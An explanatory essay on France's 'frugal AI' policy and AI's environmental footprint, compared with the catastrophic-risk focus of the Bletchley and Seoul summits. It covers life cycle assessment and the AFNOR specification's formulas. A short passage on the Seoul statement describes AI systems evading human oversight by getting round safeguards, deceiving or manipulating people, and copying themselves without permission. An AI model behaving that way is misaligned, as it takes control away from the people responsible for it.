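# Frugal AI and the environmental footprint of AI as a competing risk priority in France

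## What frugal AI means and which two kinds of risk are compared

French public bodies use "frugal AI" (*IA frugale*) to mean artificial intelligence whose makers and users try to cut the total resources it consumes. These makers and users ask whether a task needs AI, whether a simpler result would do, and how to run the system efficiently. The idea is related to *sobriété numérique*, or digital sobriety, the French policy aim of limiting digital consumption. In June 2024 AFNOR, the national standards body, published a specification for frugal AI. In the same years British officials built much of their AI policy around catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes mass harm because people misuse it or lose control of it.

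Why did France, a country with strong AI research, prioritise the environmental footprint of AI when Britain prioritised catastrophic risk? Did concern about the footprint displace concern about catastrophe (the displacement claim), or had other causes already kept catastrophic risk from becoming a priority? Lack of expertise is a poor explanation. The telecoms regulator Arcep reports in *Generative AI* (2026) that the French government launched a national AI strategy in 2018 and that researchers trained BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer.

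The French state's position shifted in autumn 2026. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call, a declaration that covers misuse and loss of control. Its full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains no commitment on energy, water or minerals.

Frugality is easy to confuse with efficiency. An engineer who halves the electricity used for each chatbot answer makes the chatbot more efficient, while a town hall is being frugal if it decides not to install a chatbot because a searchable web page would serve residents just as well. Even French public bodies blur this distinction. In a short public overview, *Où se cachent les impacts environnementaux de l’IA*, the regulator Arcep argues that frugal AI need not perform worse, because the best models don't always use the most energy. This argument is about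 efficiency and doesn't address whether people needed the AI's answers.

Six French bodies recur in this history:

- ADEME, the state agency for ecological transition, commissions and publishes studies of environmental impact, including the impact of digital technology.
- Arcep regulates telecoms, post and press distribution, and has legal powers to collect environmental data from network, data-centre and cloud companies.
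- AFNOR develops and publishes French national standards.
- Ecolab is the environment ministry's unit for innovation and data.
- The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) is an assembly of employers, unions and associations that advises the government and parliament.
- The parliamentary science office (OPECST) brings together deputies and senators who study scientific and technical questions for parliament.

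Writing about the environment is part of the job of ADEME, Arcep and Ecolab, so the amount they publish on it is weak evidence of how the French state as a whole ranks the risks of AI.

### Where the footprint comes from

A request to a chatbot travels from a phone or laptop over a network to a data centre, a building full of servers, where specialised chips compute the reply. Devices, networks and data centres all add to the environmental footprint. Arcep judged that data centres contribute the most for generative AI, which produces text, images or video.

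AI hardware harms the environment even before it is switched on. Mining and refining the metals in chips often pollutes soil, consumes water and harms biodiversity. Chip factories use large amounts of energy, chemicals and very pure water. In use, chips draw far more power than they used to. Comparable hardware drew 300 to 400 watts in 2017, while some companies planned hardware for 2026 that would draw as much as 1,400 watts.

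Servers turn that electricity into heat, so operators must cool them. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy a whole data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. Arcep's survey of French operators found an average of 1.42 for 2024, so for every 100 kilowatt-hours that reached the computing equipment, the buildings used another 42.

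The carbon emissions from a computing job's electricity equal the electricity used by the servers, multiplied by PUE and by the carbon intensity of the local supply (the greenhouse gases emitted per kilowatt-hour, in grams of CO2 equivalent). In Poland, where carbon intensity averaged 581 grams in 2024, a job that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours at the servers in a building with a PUE of 1.4 emits about 813 kilograms. The same job emits 112 kilograms in Finland, at 80 grams per kilowatt-hour. Arcep put the carbon content of Polish electricity at 17.6 times that of French electricity, so the job would emit roughly 46 kilograms in France. A French data centre's footprint therefore looks small if only the carbon from its electricity is counted, but the data centre still needs land, water, metals and a large grid connection.

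Water use is harder to count because the total depends on what is included. Many data-centre cooling systems consume water on site, and power stations use more to generate the electricity. Arcep cites a 2023 estimate by Li and colleagues that training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took 700,000 litres of water to cool the data centres over 15 days. The estimate for the same training run rises fivefold, to 3.5 million litres, when it includes the water used to generate the electricity.

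Training builds a model from data, and inference is each later use of the model to answer a request. Training uses a lot of energy in one long run on hundreds or thousands of chips. A single inference uses very little, but users may repeat it billions of times, so the total depends on how popular the service becomes and what people ask it to make. The two also call for different remedies. No user is waiting for a response during training, so a developer can choose a site with a low-carbon grid. Inference grows with the habits of millions of people and the decisions of companies that build AI into search engines and messaging apps. Advocates of digital sobriety want to question that growth.

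### Life cycle assessment and the rebound effect

Life cycle assessment is the standardised method for adding up these impacts. The assessor tracks devices, networks and data centres from mining to disposal, and reports several environmental indicators, not just carbon.

The choice of indicators can change the advice. According to Arcep, a 2026 ADEME study of the graphics cards that run AI found that using the cards had more impact than making them on most indicators, and accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of their carbon footprint. Manufacturing was still significant on the indicators linked to raw materials. Considering metals as well as carbon might therefore lead a buyer to keep old cards running instead of replacing them early with more efficient ones.

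The effects described so far are direct, meaning they come from the equipment itself. Indirect effects come from how people use the technology, and they can help or harm the environment. Arcep gives the example of the energy sector, where AI can help companies extract fossil fuels but can also help grid operators take in more renewable power. An ordinary ("attributional") life cycle assessment describes a system as it stands and misses these consequences. A "consequential" assessment compares a world with the system to a world without it. This suits policy better, but the result depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the world without the system. Arcep found no study that settles the net environmental effect of generative AI. The French case for treating the footprint as a risk is stronger for direct effects, because analysts can at least weigh equipment and meter electricity.

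The indirect effect that matters most for frugal AI is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper, people use more of it, and the extra use cancels some or all of the gain. For example, a household whose bill falls after it installs a smart heating system may turn the thermostat up, losing part of the saving. When the extra use exceeds the original saving, economists call this the Jevons paradox.

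Arcep sees the same pattern in AI chips. Each generation has done more computing per unit of electricity, yet the power needed to train leading models has doubled every year, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI. These figures show that growth outran efficiency, but not that efficiency caused the growth, which a rebound in the strict sense requires. Investors' money and competition between laboratories would have made training runs larger anyway. Still, if even part of the growth is rebound, efficiency alone will not cap the footprint, and someone has to ask how much AI is enough. This reasoning leads people from efficient AI to frugal AI.

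### What catastrophic risk covers

In English-language safety debates, catastrophic risk takes two main forms. One is misuse, in which a person or group uses a capable model to help develop a biological or chemical weapon or to mount a large cyberattack. The other is loss of control, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. Researchers usually trace loss of control to misalignment, a gap between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which the harm ends human life or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

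Writers on the subject often discuss these dangers alongside more ordinary ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) brings together scientific evidence with the help of more than 100 contributors. It is part of a series that the governments at the first AI safety summit commissioned. A summary from IISD, a sustainability institute, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, lists three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes biological, chemical and cyber threats, while malfunctions include loss of control and unreliability. The systemic risks on IISD's list concern labour markets and human autonomy, and the list does not include energy or water.

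A government can measure AI's environmental footprint more easily than the risk of an AI catastrophe. The footprint grows a little with every chip and every request, and a regulator can meter much of it today. There is no series of past AI catastrophes to average, so officials have to rely on tests of what a model can do, smaller incidents, and judgement about systems that do not exist yet. A ministry that likes audited figures will find the footprint easier to handle, whichever danger it thinks is greater.

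A state can address both kinds of risk at once. The same companies hold the information that both kinds of regulator want, and one law could require them to report both electricity use and dangerous capabilities. If the two concerns compete, they compete for officials' time, money and space on an agenda. Summit texts are useful evidence of this because negotiators have to decide what to put first.

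### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the British government described the summit's purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union and 28 countries, including France, the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

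The governments called everyday problems such as bias, privacy and deceptive content critically important, but they focused their joint agenda on frontier AI. They named misuse and failures of control as the sources of substantial risk, singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration lists clean energy, biodiversity and climate among the fields where the signatories hoped AI would help, but it doesn't mention the electricity or water that AI itself consumes.

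Britain and South Korea co-chaired the next meeting, the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration with an annex on safety science, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. France joined both. The Australian Government published the texts together in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which makes their order of priorities easy to see.

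The ministers' statement had sections on safety, innovation and inclusivity. In the safety section, they described "severe" risks in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. A model might give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers accepted a role in identifying the thresholds at which such risks would become severe unless someone reduced them.

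Later in their statement, under innovation, the ministers encouraged developers and users of AI to consider their energy and resource consumption, and companies to adopt low-power chips and environmentally friendly data centres. In French terms, these are efficiency measures. No one at Seoul proposed asking whether a given use of AI was worth having. The leaders included environmentally sustainable development of AI in a long sentence about good governance, next to linguistic and gender diversity.

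British officials put severe risks first, titling their closing press release from the Seoul summit *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But AI's environmental footprint also entered the summit series in Seoul, months before France hosted the Paris summit, and the ministers praised the co-chairs for their work on "sustainability and resilience" as well as on safety.

France was part of the consensus on catastrophic risk. It had endorsed all of these texts, including the passages on weapons and loss of control. The Seoul ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before the next summit, the AI Action Summit in France.

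## How the environment entered French AI policy, 2018 to 2024

By the time France joined the Seoul texts in May 2024, French politicians had been arguing about the environmental footprint of digital technology for more than five years. AI was a small part of that argument until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the ideas that French officials later applied to AI came from disputes over phones, streamed video and mobile networks.

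### Digital sobriety before ChatGPT

In October 2018 The Shift Project, a Paris think tank that campaigns for a low-carbon economy, published *Lean ICT*, a report calling for digital sobriety. Its working group estimated that digital technology's share of world greenhouse gas emissions had risen from 2.5 per cent in 2013 to 3.7 per cent. The group advised buying the least powerful equipment that will do the job, replacing it as seldom as possible, and cutting needless uses that consume a lot of energy. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow because someone has to decide which uses are needless.

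An analyst at the International Energy Agency found that The Shift Project had publicised a figure for half an hour of streamed video that was far too high. In 2020 the think tank admitted that a confusion between bits and bytes had inflated the figure eightfold. The phrase *sobriété numérique* stayed in use despite the error, and senators and regulators soon adopted it.

In March 2018 Cédric Villani, a Fields medallist and National Assembly member for President Macron's party, gave the government his report on AI strategy. One of its six parts was about using AI to make the economy greener. Villani warned that by 2040 the world's need for data storage might exceed the available production of silicon. He called for public funding for research into AI that uses less energy, and for a platform to measure the environmental impact of digital services.

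Villani was at least as interested in what AI could do for nature. He predicted that it would help people understand ecosystems in their full biological complexity, manage energy and other resources better, and encourage biodiversity. *Impacts de l'intelligence artificielle*, the opinion Tatot and Vermot Desroches drafted for the CESE, still quoted him on this six years later (2024, p. 12).

None of the six parts of Villani's report was about superintelligence, the idea of an AI far more capable than any human. The part on ethics covered opaque algorithms, discrimination, predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Parliament's science office, OPECST, had set a similar tone a year earlier, calling in the title of its March 2017 report for an AI that was "mastered, useful and demystified". French politicians were therefore trying to calm fears about AI before its electricity use became a political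 subject. This counts against the displacement claim, at least as an account of how the French position began.

Villani's ecological chapter had little visible effect on the first round of spending. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, concluded in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the strategy's first phase, from 2018 to 2022, covered only some of the issues identified in March 2018 (p. 7). The state spent about €1.3 billion, mainly on research. The court lists defence and security, public services and the spread of AI through the economy as the other fields covered, but not the environment. It credits France with "significant" progress on frugality and trust in the second phase, from 2023 to 2025 (p. 8). The government programmed €1.1 billion for this phase, a third less than it had announced, and had paid out only 35 per cent of the money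 by the end of June 2025.

### 5G, and what became binding

In 2020 the footprint of digital technology became a party-political issue. In June the Citizens' Climate Convention, an assembly of 150 people chosen by lot, asked for a moratorium on 5G mobile networks until the state had assessed their effects on health and the climate. In September about seventy left-wing and Green politicians, including the new mayors of Lyon and Bordeaux, made the same demand. Macron answered that he did not believe "the Amish model" would solve today's ecological problems. His government opened the 5G frequency auction at the end of the month and raised about €2.8 billion.

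The campaigners against 5G lost, but the dispute produced a useful estimate of its climate impact. In December 2020 the High Council on Climate, an independent advisory body, calculated that 5G could add between 2.7 and 6.7 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent to France's carbon footprint in 2030. The footprint of the whole digital sector was then about 15 million tonnes. Most of the increase would come from making new phones and network equipment, much of it abroad, so France's low-carbon electricity would do little to prevent it. A few years later, people made the same argument about AI chips.

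Patrick Chaize, a senator from the centre-right Republicans, chaired an inquiry that estimated digital technology's share of French emissions at 2 per cent in 2019 and warned that this share could reach 6.7 per cent by 2040. He and fellow senators then tabled the bill that became the law of 15 November 2021 on the environmental footprint of digital technology, usually called the *loi REEN*.

Parliament included several measures in that law, none of them specific to AI. Schools and engineering courses must teach digital sobriety. Towns of more than 50,000 people had to adopt a "responsible digital" strategy by 2025. Data-centre operators must meet environmental conditions to qualify for a reduced rate of electricity tax. The senators had wanted obligations for large providers on the design of websites and online services, but Parliament settled for guidelines, which Arcep and its partners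 published in May 2024.

A second law, of 23 December 2021, let Arcep demand environmental data from companies. The regulator published its first yearly survey in 2022, covering the four main telecoms operators, and later extended it to device makers and data-centre operators. Companies have to answer the survey, but they do not have to consume less. This was typical of the period, when French law required companies to disclose their footprint but very rarely to reduce it.

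The early figures also drew attention away from AI. In January 2022 ADEME and Arcep attributed 79 per cent of the digital sector's carbon footprint to devices such as televisions and phones, and 16 per cent to data centres. They left out data centres abroad that serve French users, and much of the computing for American AI services takes place there.

### How a green AI project can do harm

While Parliament was legislating on phones and networks, four French computer scientists examined the hope in Villani's chapter that AI could help the environment. In *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment*, Ligozat, Bugeau and colleagues (2021) asked whether "AI for green" projects, which use AI to save energy or protect nature, still help once the AI's own impacts are included. They found that hardly anyone had checked. Advocates of these projects mentioned the AI's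 impacts briefly, if at all. Researchers who did measure AI's footprint mostly counted the electricity that computers use and converted it into carbon emissions.

A well-known early study compared the emissions from training language models to those of 300 flights between New York and San Francisco. Other researchers later showed that a low-carbon site and a leaner model could cut the emissions by a factor of 100. But Ligozat and her co-authors observe that the later team also excluded the manufacture and disposal of the machines.

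Leaving out manufacturing matters especially in France, where electricity is low in carbon, so running a server emits little and making it accounts for a larger share of the total. The four researchers cite a French data centre with only ordinary processors, where production caused around 40 per cent of the equipment's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2021 they lacked life cycle data for the graphics processors that run most AI. The impact of equipment at the end of its life was even harder to assess, because about 80 per cent of the world's electrical and electronic waste is not formally collected.

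They proposed to remedy this by using life cycle assessment to compare an application with and without AI. The assessor first defines a "functional unit", the service that both versions must deliver, such as heating one square metre to 20°C for a year. In that example, the assessor then compares an ordinary building with a smart one. The assessment of the AI version must include every device involved: thermostats, sensors, network equipment, the servers that train and run the model, and the terminals developers use. If other programs share a server, the assessor allocates part of its impact to the AI, for instance in proportion to running time.

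In symbols, let G be the impact that the AI avoids in the building. Let P, U and E be the impacts of producing the AI's equipment, using it and disposing of it. The project helps the environment only if

G − (P + U + E) > 0.

Someone who counts only U can report a gain where the full sum gives a loss. Suppose a smart heating system saves an electrically heated office 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year for five years. At Poland's average carbon intensity of 581 grams per kilowatt-hour, the office avoids about 2.9 tonnes of emissions. At the French average of roughly 33 grams, it avoids 165 kilograms. If making and scrapping the sensors and servers emits 300 kilograms (an invented figure), the system cuts emissions by about 2.6 tonnes in Poland but adds about 135 kilograms in France, before counting the electricity it runs on.

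A project's net environmental effect can also be positive on one indicator and negative on another. Ligozat and colleagues therefore want assessors to include at least the indicator that the project claims to improve. For an energy-saving project, that indicator is carbon. For a wildlife-monitoring project, a carbon figure alone is not enough, and the assessor should look at effects on plants and animals.

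This does not show that green AI projects usually fail. When a model improves the heating of ten thousand buildings, the footprint of its training is very small per building, though each building still needs its own sensors. The researchers also acknowledge that their method measures only a service's technical potential, which people may not realise in practice. Their work established that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who claims an environmental benefit for AI, and that they owe the public the full calculation. A general chatbot has no environmental saving to offset its footprint, so its defenders have to argue that its answers are worth the resources. Advocates of digital sobriety had been asking for that argument since 2018.

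### How French institutions ranked the risks in 2024

ChatGPT led French institutions to consider both kinds of risk at the same time. In July 2023 the two chambers of Parliament asked OPECST for a report on recent developments in AI. That September Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, which delivered *IA : notre ambition pour la France* ("AI: our ambition for France") in March 2024. The CESE adopted its opinion in September 2024, three months after AFNOR published its specification for frugal AI. OPECST finished its report in November. The Commission's report, the CESE's opinion and OPECST's report were all advisory.

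The Commission's fifteen members called their opening chapter "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". On page 31 of the official English edition, they write that no AI yet outperforms people at everything and that none endangers the survival of humanity. They add that such prospects may never materialise and "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". People who quote the passage as evidence of French indifference tend to leave out what follows. The members go on to set out a short but real safety policy, saying that these prospects call for vigilance and that France must therefore have the means to evaluate the most advanced systems and the governance to respond to new risks, at home and internationally.

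They were more worried that France would suffer "economic and geopolitical downgrading" if it held back (pages 37 and 38), and they gave the example of China, which closed itself to trade and new technology and then fell far behind Europe. They estimated that AI could add between €250 billion and €420 billion to French GDP over ten years. Their report was mainly about growth, but they also called for evaluation of advanced AI and recommended making France a pioneer of AI "for the planet", through more transparency about impacts, research on low-impact models and the use of AI in the energy transition.

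Critics responded with a counter-report called *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), a play on the title of the Commission's report. They objected that the Commission had no AI safety expert. They were right, at least if "safety" means the study of catastrophic risk. The members included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and one of the best-known sceptics about existential risk, and Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral. The closest to a safety specialist was Nozha Boujemaa, who had worked on trustworthy AI, a field more concerned with reliability and bias.

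The objection matters because, on page 31, the Commission's members judged the danger by whether any AI could already outdo humans at everything. A specialist would probably have told them that this is the wrong test. A model could help someone make a biological weapon while being worse than a child at many other tasks, and a system could escape human control without being better than people at everything. Two months after the Commission reported, France endorsed a ministerial statement in Seoul that described such dangers without making them depend on AI generally surpassing humans.

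Still, the lack of safety experts is only a partial explanation. The Commission had no member known chiefly for environmental assessment either, yet it made a recommendation on the environment. It also called for state evaluation of advanced models, which a safety expert would very likely have ranked near the top.

Aghion, an economist, and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, co-chaired the Commission and presented its conclusions to Parliament's science office on 26 March 2024 (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). The office's own rapporteurs, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024), then gave several times more space to existential risk and related subjects than to the environment in *ChatGPT, et après ?*. Pages 171 to 182 cover artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could match people across the board), the "singularity" that some expect to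 follow it, and existential risk. Pages 191 to 193 cover energy and environmental risks, and page 127 has a further passage on frugal AI.

The rapporteurs headed the long passage with a reference to "Terminator"-style scenarios. Their main argument, stated in a sub-heading on page 171, is that AGI is possible but uncertain, so the singularity and existential risk are even less probable. This logic is sound for dangers that require AGI, but it doesn't settle how probable AGI is or how much a country should spend to guard against an unlikely disaster on that scale. The rapporteurs gave about five pages to "techno-pessimists", who in their account want either a moratorium or transhumanism, the enhancement of humans through technology. They gave about one page to "moderate pessimists", who see a threat and propose preventive measures.

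Corinne Narassiguin, a Socialist senator, summarised this more briefly when the rapporteurs presented their work on 28 November. According to the minutes (OPECST, *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »*, 2024), she called AGI "uncertain and distant" (p. 7) and described the scaling laws, which link a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, as scientifically fragile. She contrasted Elon Musk, who fears an existential risk, with LeCun, who thinks that today's AI lacks common sense and real autonomy. She added that people who fear existential risk often favour transhumanist solutions, such as merging humans with machines.

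That was a misleading picture of the field. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, asks for testing and regulation and does not propose merging people with computers. An audience that heard only about Musk could easily have taken catastrophic risk to be an eccentric concern of billionaires.

A page later in the minutes, Narassiguin turned to the environment and stopped hedging. She called AI's environmental impact "considerable", said its energy needs were exploding and threatened France's climate goals, and described frugal AI as "an imperative" (p. 8). Her language on misuse was less emphatic than this but firmer than in her hedged remarks. She warned of large-scale attacks with malicious software and the theft of sensitive data (p. 7), and proposed ordinary remedies: more secure models, risk analysis and cybersecurity training for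 developers.

This ranking had support across party lines. The three rapporteurs who signed the report came from the far-right National Rally, the Republicans and the Socialists, and one of them, Patrick Chaize, was the senator behind the *loi REEN*. A fourth, from Macron's camp, had worked on the report until she lost her seat in July 2024. Four years after the 5G quarrel, saying that digital technology used too much energy carried little political risk in Parliament.

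The CESE went furthest on the environment and did not discuss catastrophe. This omission is not evidence that it dismissed the risk, since the council had given the work to its environment committee, and Tatot and Vermot Desroches state that they deliberately left ethical and societal questions for later work (p. 11). They also saw a gap to fill. They wrote that the EU's AI Act was not designed to deal with environmental issues (p. 10), and most action on AI and the environment had been national. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption but does not limit it.

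The two rapporteurs wrote on page 9 that AI's environmental impact remained "relatively low" and that nobody could yet say whether AI's benefits would outweigh it. But they were worried about the trend. Google said it got three times as much computing from the same electricity as five years before, yet its electricity consumption had doubled between 2018 and 2022. The rapporteurs also suspected that most of the resources would go into content of little social use.

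Some of their numbers need correcting. They put AI's electricity at less than 0.03 per cent of the world's energy use, citing 4.5 gigawatt-hours out of 170,000 terawatt-hours in a footnote, but those figures give a share about 11,000 times smaller. The percentage works only if the 4.5 is gigawatts of power drawn all year, or about 39 terawatt-hours. That is about 0.13 per cent of the world's electricity alone, which is roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours. They also write that AI could "consume" 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, slightly more than Denmark (p. 5). The range matches a projection by Li and colleagues for water withdrawn, some of which returns to its source, and Li's team compared it to four to six Denmarks. Some of these errors understate AI's footprint and others overstate it, so they look like haste rather than bias, but they show that even a careful French institution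 handled the figures loosely in 2024.

Tatot and Vermot Desroches made nine recommendations (pp. 6–7). They wanted companies to disclose what their AI consumes, so that assessors could rate it and users could choose the most frugal systems. They also recommended that users be able to switch off AI features in their applications, and that France put AI's environmental record on the international agenda with a major event modelled on COP21, the 2015 climate conference in Paris.

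The CESE's third recommendation comes closer than anything else in the three texts to letting environmental concerns displace other AI priorities. It called on the state to concentrate public funding for AI research on frugal AI and on AI designed directly for environmental purposes. Read literally, that would leave little for research on the safety of advanced models, or for most other AI research. However, the CESE has no budget to allocate, and the Cour des comptes reports that the main aim of the national AI strategy's second phase was still to spread AI through the economy.

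In these three texts, French institutions applied different standards of proof to environmental and catastrophic risks. The CESE thought AI's environmental impact was still relatively low, and the Commission thought existential risk was still hypothetical, so the case for acting on either risk depended largely on how they expected AI to develop. On the environment, the CESE and OPECST projected the current trend forward and called for immediate action, but on catastrophic risk, the Commission and OPECST pointed to the limits of existing systems. Narassiguin doubted the scaling laws in one part of her speech and relied on soaring energy demand in another, even though companies were buying that electricity largely because they believed in scaling.

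A reasonable defence of this is that officials could measure energy use but had no past AI catastrophes to count. But the lack of a track record is also a reason to investigate a danger, and only the Commission explicitly asked for such investigation, when it called for a national capacity to evaluate advanced models.

The institutions had not agreed on what frugality meant either. Patrick Chaize told his OPECST colleagues that AI had to become "frugal and efficient", which he explained as doing more with less (p. 5). This describes efficiency, a goal any chip manufacturer would share. The CESE wanted people to choose the most frugal uses as well as the most frugal systems. Its model was the rule that French planners apply to environmental damage, which is to avoid it if possible, then reduce it, and offset only what remains.

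## The AFNOR frugal AI specification of June 2024

AFNOR published SPEC 2314, the *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, in June 2024. The document is about a hundred pages long and contains definitions, a method for calculating the environmental impact of an AI service, 31 good practices, and rules for companies that want to advertise a service as frugal. More than a hundred people had agreed on its definition of frugality before Chaize and the CESE's rapporteurs gave the term different meanings in autumn 2024.

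Ecolab started the project and, according to its *Launch of the working group*, presented the plan to interested organisations on 15 January 2024 and allowed six months for the work. Juliette Fropier of Ecolab ran the group, and the postal company La Poste paid part of the cost. Many of the people who had argued about digital sobriety since 2018 took part. The acknowledgements include staff of ADEME and Arcep, two members of The Shift Project, and Anne-Laure Ligozat and Aurélie Bugeau, who had co-written the 2021 study of "AI for green" projects. Orange, Thales, Schneider Electric and Capgemini also sent people, but nobody from Mistral, OpenAI or Google is listed.

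An AFNOR specification ranks below a standard. In the preface, the group warns readers not to present the text as a French standard or its equivalent, since it records only the agreement of those who took part. Nobody has to follow it. The group hoped that European and international bodies would build on it, and that public buyers would use it to write environmental criteria into their contracts. Procurement is the most likely way for a voluntary text to gain some force, because suppliers that want a contract have to meet the buyer's terms.

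The group left out social and ethical questions, though it acknowledged that they are sometimes closely linked to environmental ones. For security, it referred readers to the competent authorities and cited in a footnote the national cybersecurity agency's April 2024 recommendations on generative AI. Those recommendations are about protecting a system from attackers and do not cover loss of control. The omission is weak evidence for the displacement claim, because an environment ministry had asked for a document about the environment.

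The group also took no position on how useful AI is in particular sectors, such as health or security. This exclusion is a more serious problem for the idea of frugality, because frugality as the group defined it depends on asking whether a use is worth having. In practice, each organisation has to judge its own needs, and one that has already decided it wants a chatbot is unlikely to judge them strictly.

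### Efficient systems and frugal services

The group's two main definitions are of efficiency and frugality. An efficient organisation decides what result it wants and looks for the way to achieve it with the fewest resources. A frugal organisation first limits the resources it will use, then looks for a result that is good enough, which may mean changing what it originally asked for. AFNOR measures efficiency per unit of use, but considers totals for frugality. An assessor of frugality also has to consider indirect effects, including those on people who neither make nor use the AI.

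This is why the group describes a system as efficient but a service as frugal. The system is the AI itself, and the service is what a provider offers with it, including the website, the network and the users' devices. The same speech-recognition model could run in a hospital's dictation software and in a talking toy. It would be equally efficient in both, but the toy maker would find it much harder to show that the product needed AI.

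A service counts as frugal if it meets three conditions:

- Someone has demonstrated that the task needs AI, and that a solution which consumes less would not meet the same objective.
- The producer, the provider and the client of the AI have adopted good practices to reduce its impact.
- They have questioned the uses and needs beforehand, and those uses aim to stay within planetary boundaries, the limits that scientists have proposed for nine global processes such as climate change, biodiversity loss and freshwater use.

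Ecolab's *General framework for frugal AI*, the official English summary, narrows the comparison in the first condition to a "less energy-intensive solution". The French wording covers any solution that consumes less, including less metal or water.

Planetary boundaries are the weakest part of the definition. Scientists set them for the whole Earth, and there is no agreed way to work out a bank chatbot's share. The group writes that an AI system can only be assessed relative to another system, not in absolute terms (p. 25). A provider can therefore use the method to show that its service has a smaller footprint than an alternative, but not that the service stays within planetary boundaries. Under the definition, uses need only "aim" to stay within them. The requirement to demonstrate a need for AI is much easier to apply because it involves comparing named options.

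The group added a stricter category for services that claim to benefit the environment. To qualify, a frugal service must do more good than harm over its life cycle, on an impact category that the provider names. This is the inequality that Ligozat and her co-authors proposed in 2021, applied to one indicator at a time. The group warned providers against shifting harm from one impact category to another, for example by cooling a data centre with more water to save electricity.

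### The yearly calculation

For an AI system, the group's functional unit is making the system available for one year for x requests. The result takes the form

ax + b + cy

where a is the impact of one inference, b the impact of training and other fixed costs, c the impact of one retraining, and y the number of retrainings in the year. Developers must count every training run, including the failed ones. The year should be one in which use is constant or growing at a known rate, a condition that few popular chatbots have met. For a whole service, the assessor adds the extra servers, network traffic and user devices.

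Suppose, with invented figures, that each request emits 2 grams of CO2 equivalent and that users make 100 million requests in the year. Training emits 300 tonnes, and the developer retrains the model twice, emitting 50 tonnes each time. Requests then account for 200 tonnes, training for 300 and retraining for 100. The total is 600 tonnes, or 6 grams per request. The table varies these figures.

| Case | Requests in the year | Total | Per request |
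|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | 600 t | 6 g |
| Ten times as many requests | 1 billion | 2,400 t | 2.4 g |
| Ten times as many requests, at 1 g each instead of 2 g | 1 billion | 1,400 t | 1.4 g |
| Half as many requests | 50 million | 500 t | 10 g |

If requests increase tenfold, emissions per request fall by 60 per cent but total emissions quadruple. A company could truthfully advertise the 60 per cent reduction. Even if its engineers also halve the emissions of each inference, total emissions more than double.

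In the last row, a provider that persuades its users to make half as many requests cuts total emissions by 100 tonnes, but its emissions per request rise from 6 grams to 10 because fewer requests share the fixed emissions from training. Ranking services by emissions per request would therefore put this provider lower for doing what advocates of digital sobriety ask. The saving is also small. Training the model emits 300 tonnes regardless of how much people use it, which is a good reason to question the need for a new model before training starts.

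The formula assumes that every retraining produces the same emissions. This is a weakness because developers often retrain on all the data they have collected so far, and the data keep growing. If each retraining used 50% more data than the one before, emissions rose in proportion, and the first retraining emitted 50 tonnes, four retrainings would emit about 406 tonnes, but the formula would give 200. Paz-Ruza, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *A robust methodology for long-term sustainability evaluation of Machine Learning models*, tested this kind of problem on ordinary machine-learning tasks such as classification and recommendation. They found that measuring a single train-and-test experiment severely underestimated the cumulative footprint of keeping a model up to date, while cross-validation, another common procedure, overestimated it. They expect the gap to be larger for language models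 but did not test any.

### From electricity and chips to an impact

To calculate a, b and c, the group adapted formulas that Berthelot and colleagues had developed in *Estimating the environmental impact of Generative-AI services using an LCA-based methodology* (2024). Their example was Stable Diffusion, an open model that makes images from written descriptions. For inference, the formula in Annex 3 is

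impact = Σ (C × EGM × PUE + s × F)

with the sum taken over all inferences. C is the electricity that one inference uses, EGM the environmental impact of a unit of electricity from the local grid, and PUE the overhead of the data centre. F is the impact of making, transporting and disposing of the equipment, and s is the share of the equipment's active life that the inference takes up. (The annex has a longer symbol for s.) The formula for training is the same, summed over training runs.

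Another invented example illustrates both halves of the formula. A chip draws 720 watts for ten seconds to make an image, using 0.002 kilowatt-hours. Making and scrapping the chip emit 150 kilograms, and it works half the time for five years, so ten seconds of use account for about 0.02 grams of that. With a PUE of 1.4, the electricity adds about 0.09 grams in France and 1.6 grams in Poland, at the average carbon intensities used earlier. Making and scrapping the chip therefore account for about 17 per cent of the image's emissions in France and 1 per cent in Poland. If the chip worked only a quarter of the time, the manufacturing and scrapping emissions per image would double, because the same 150 kilograms would be spread over half as many images.

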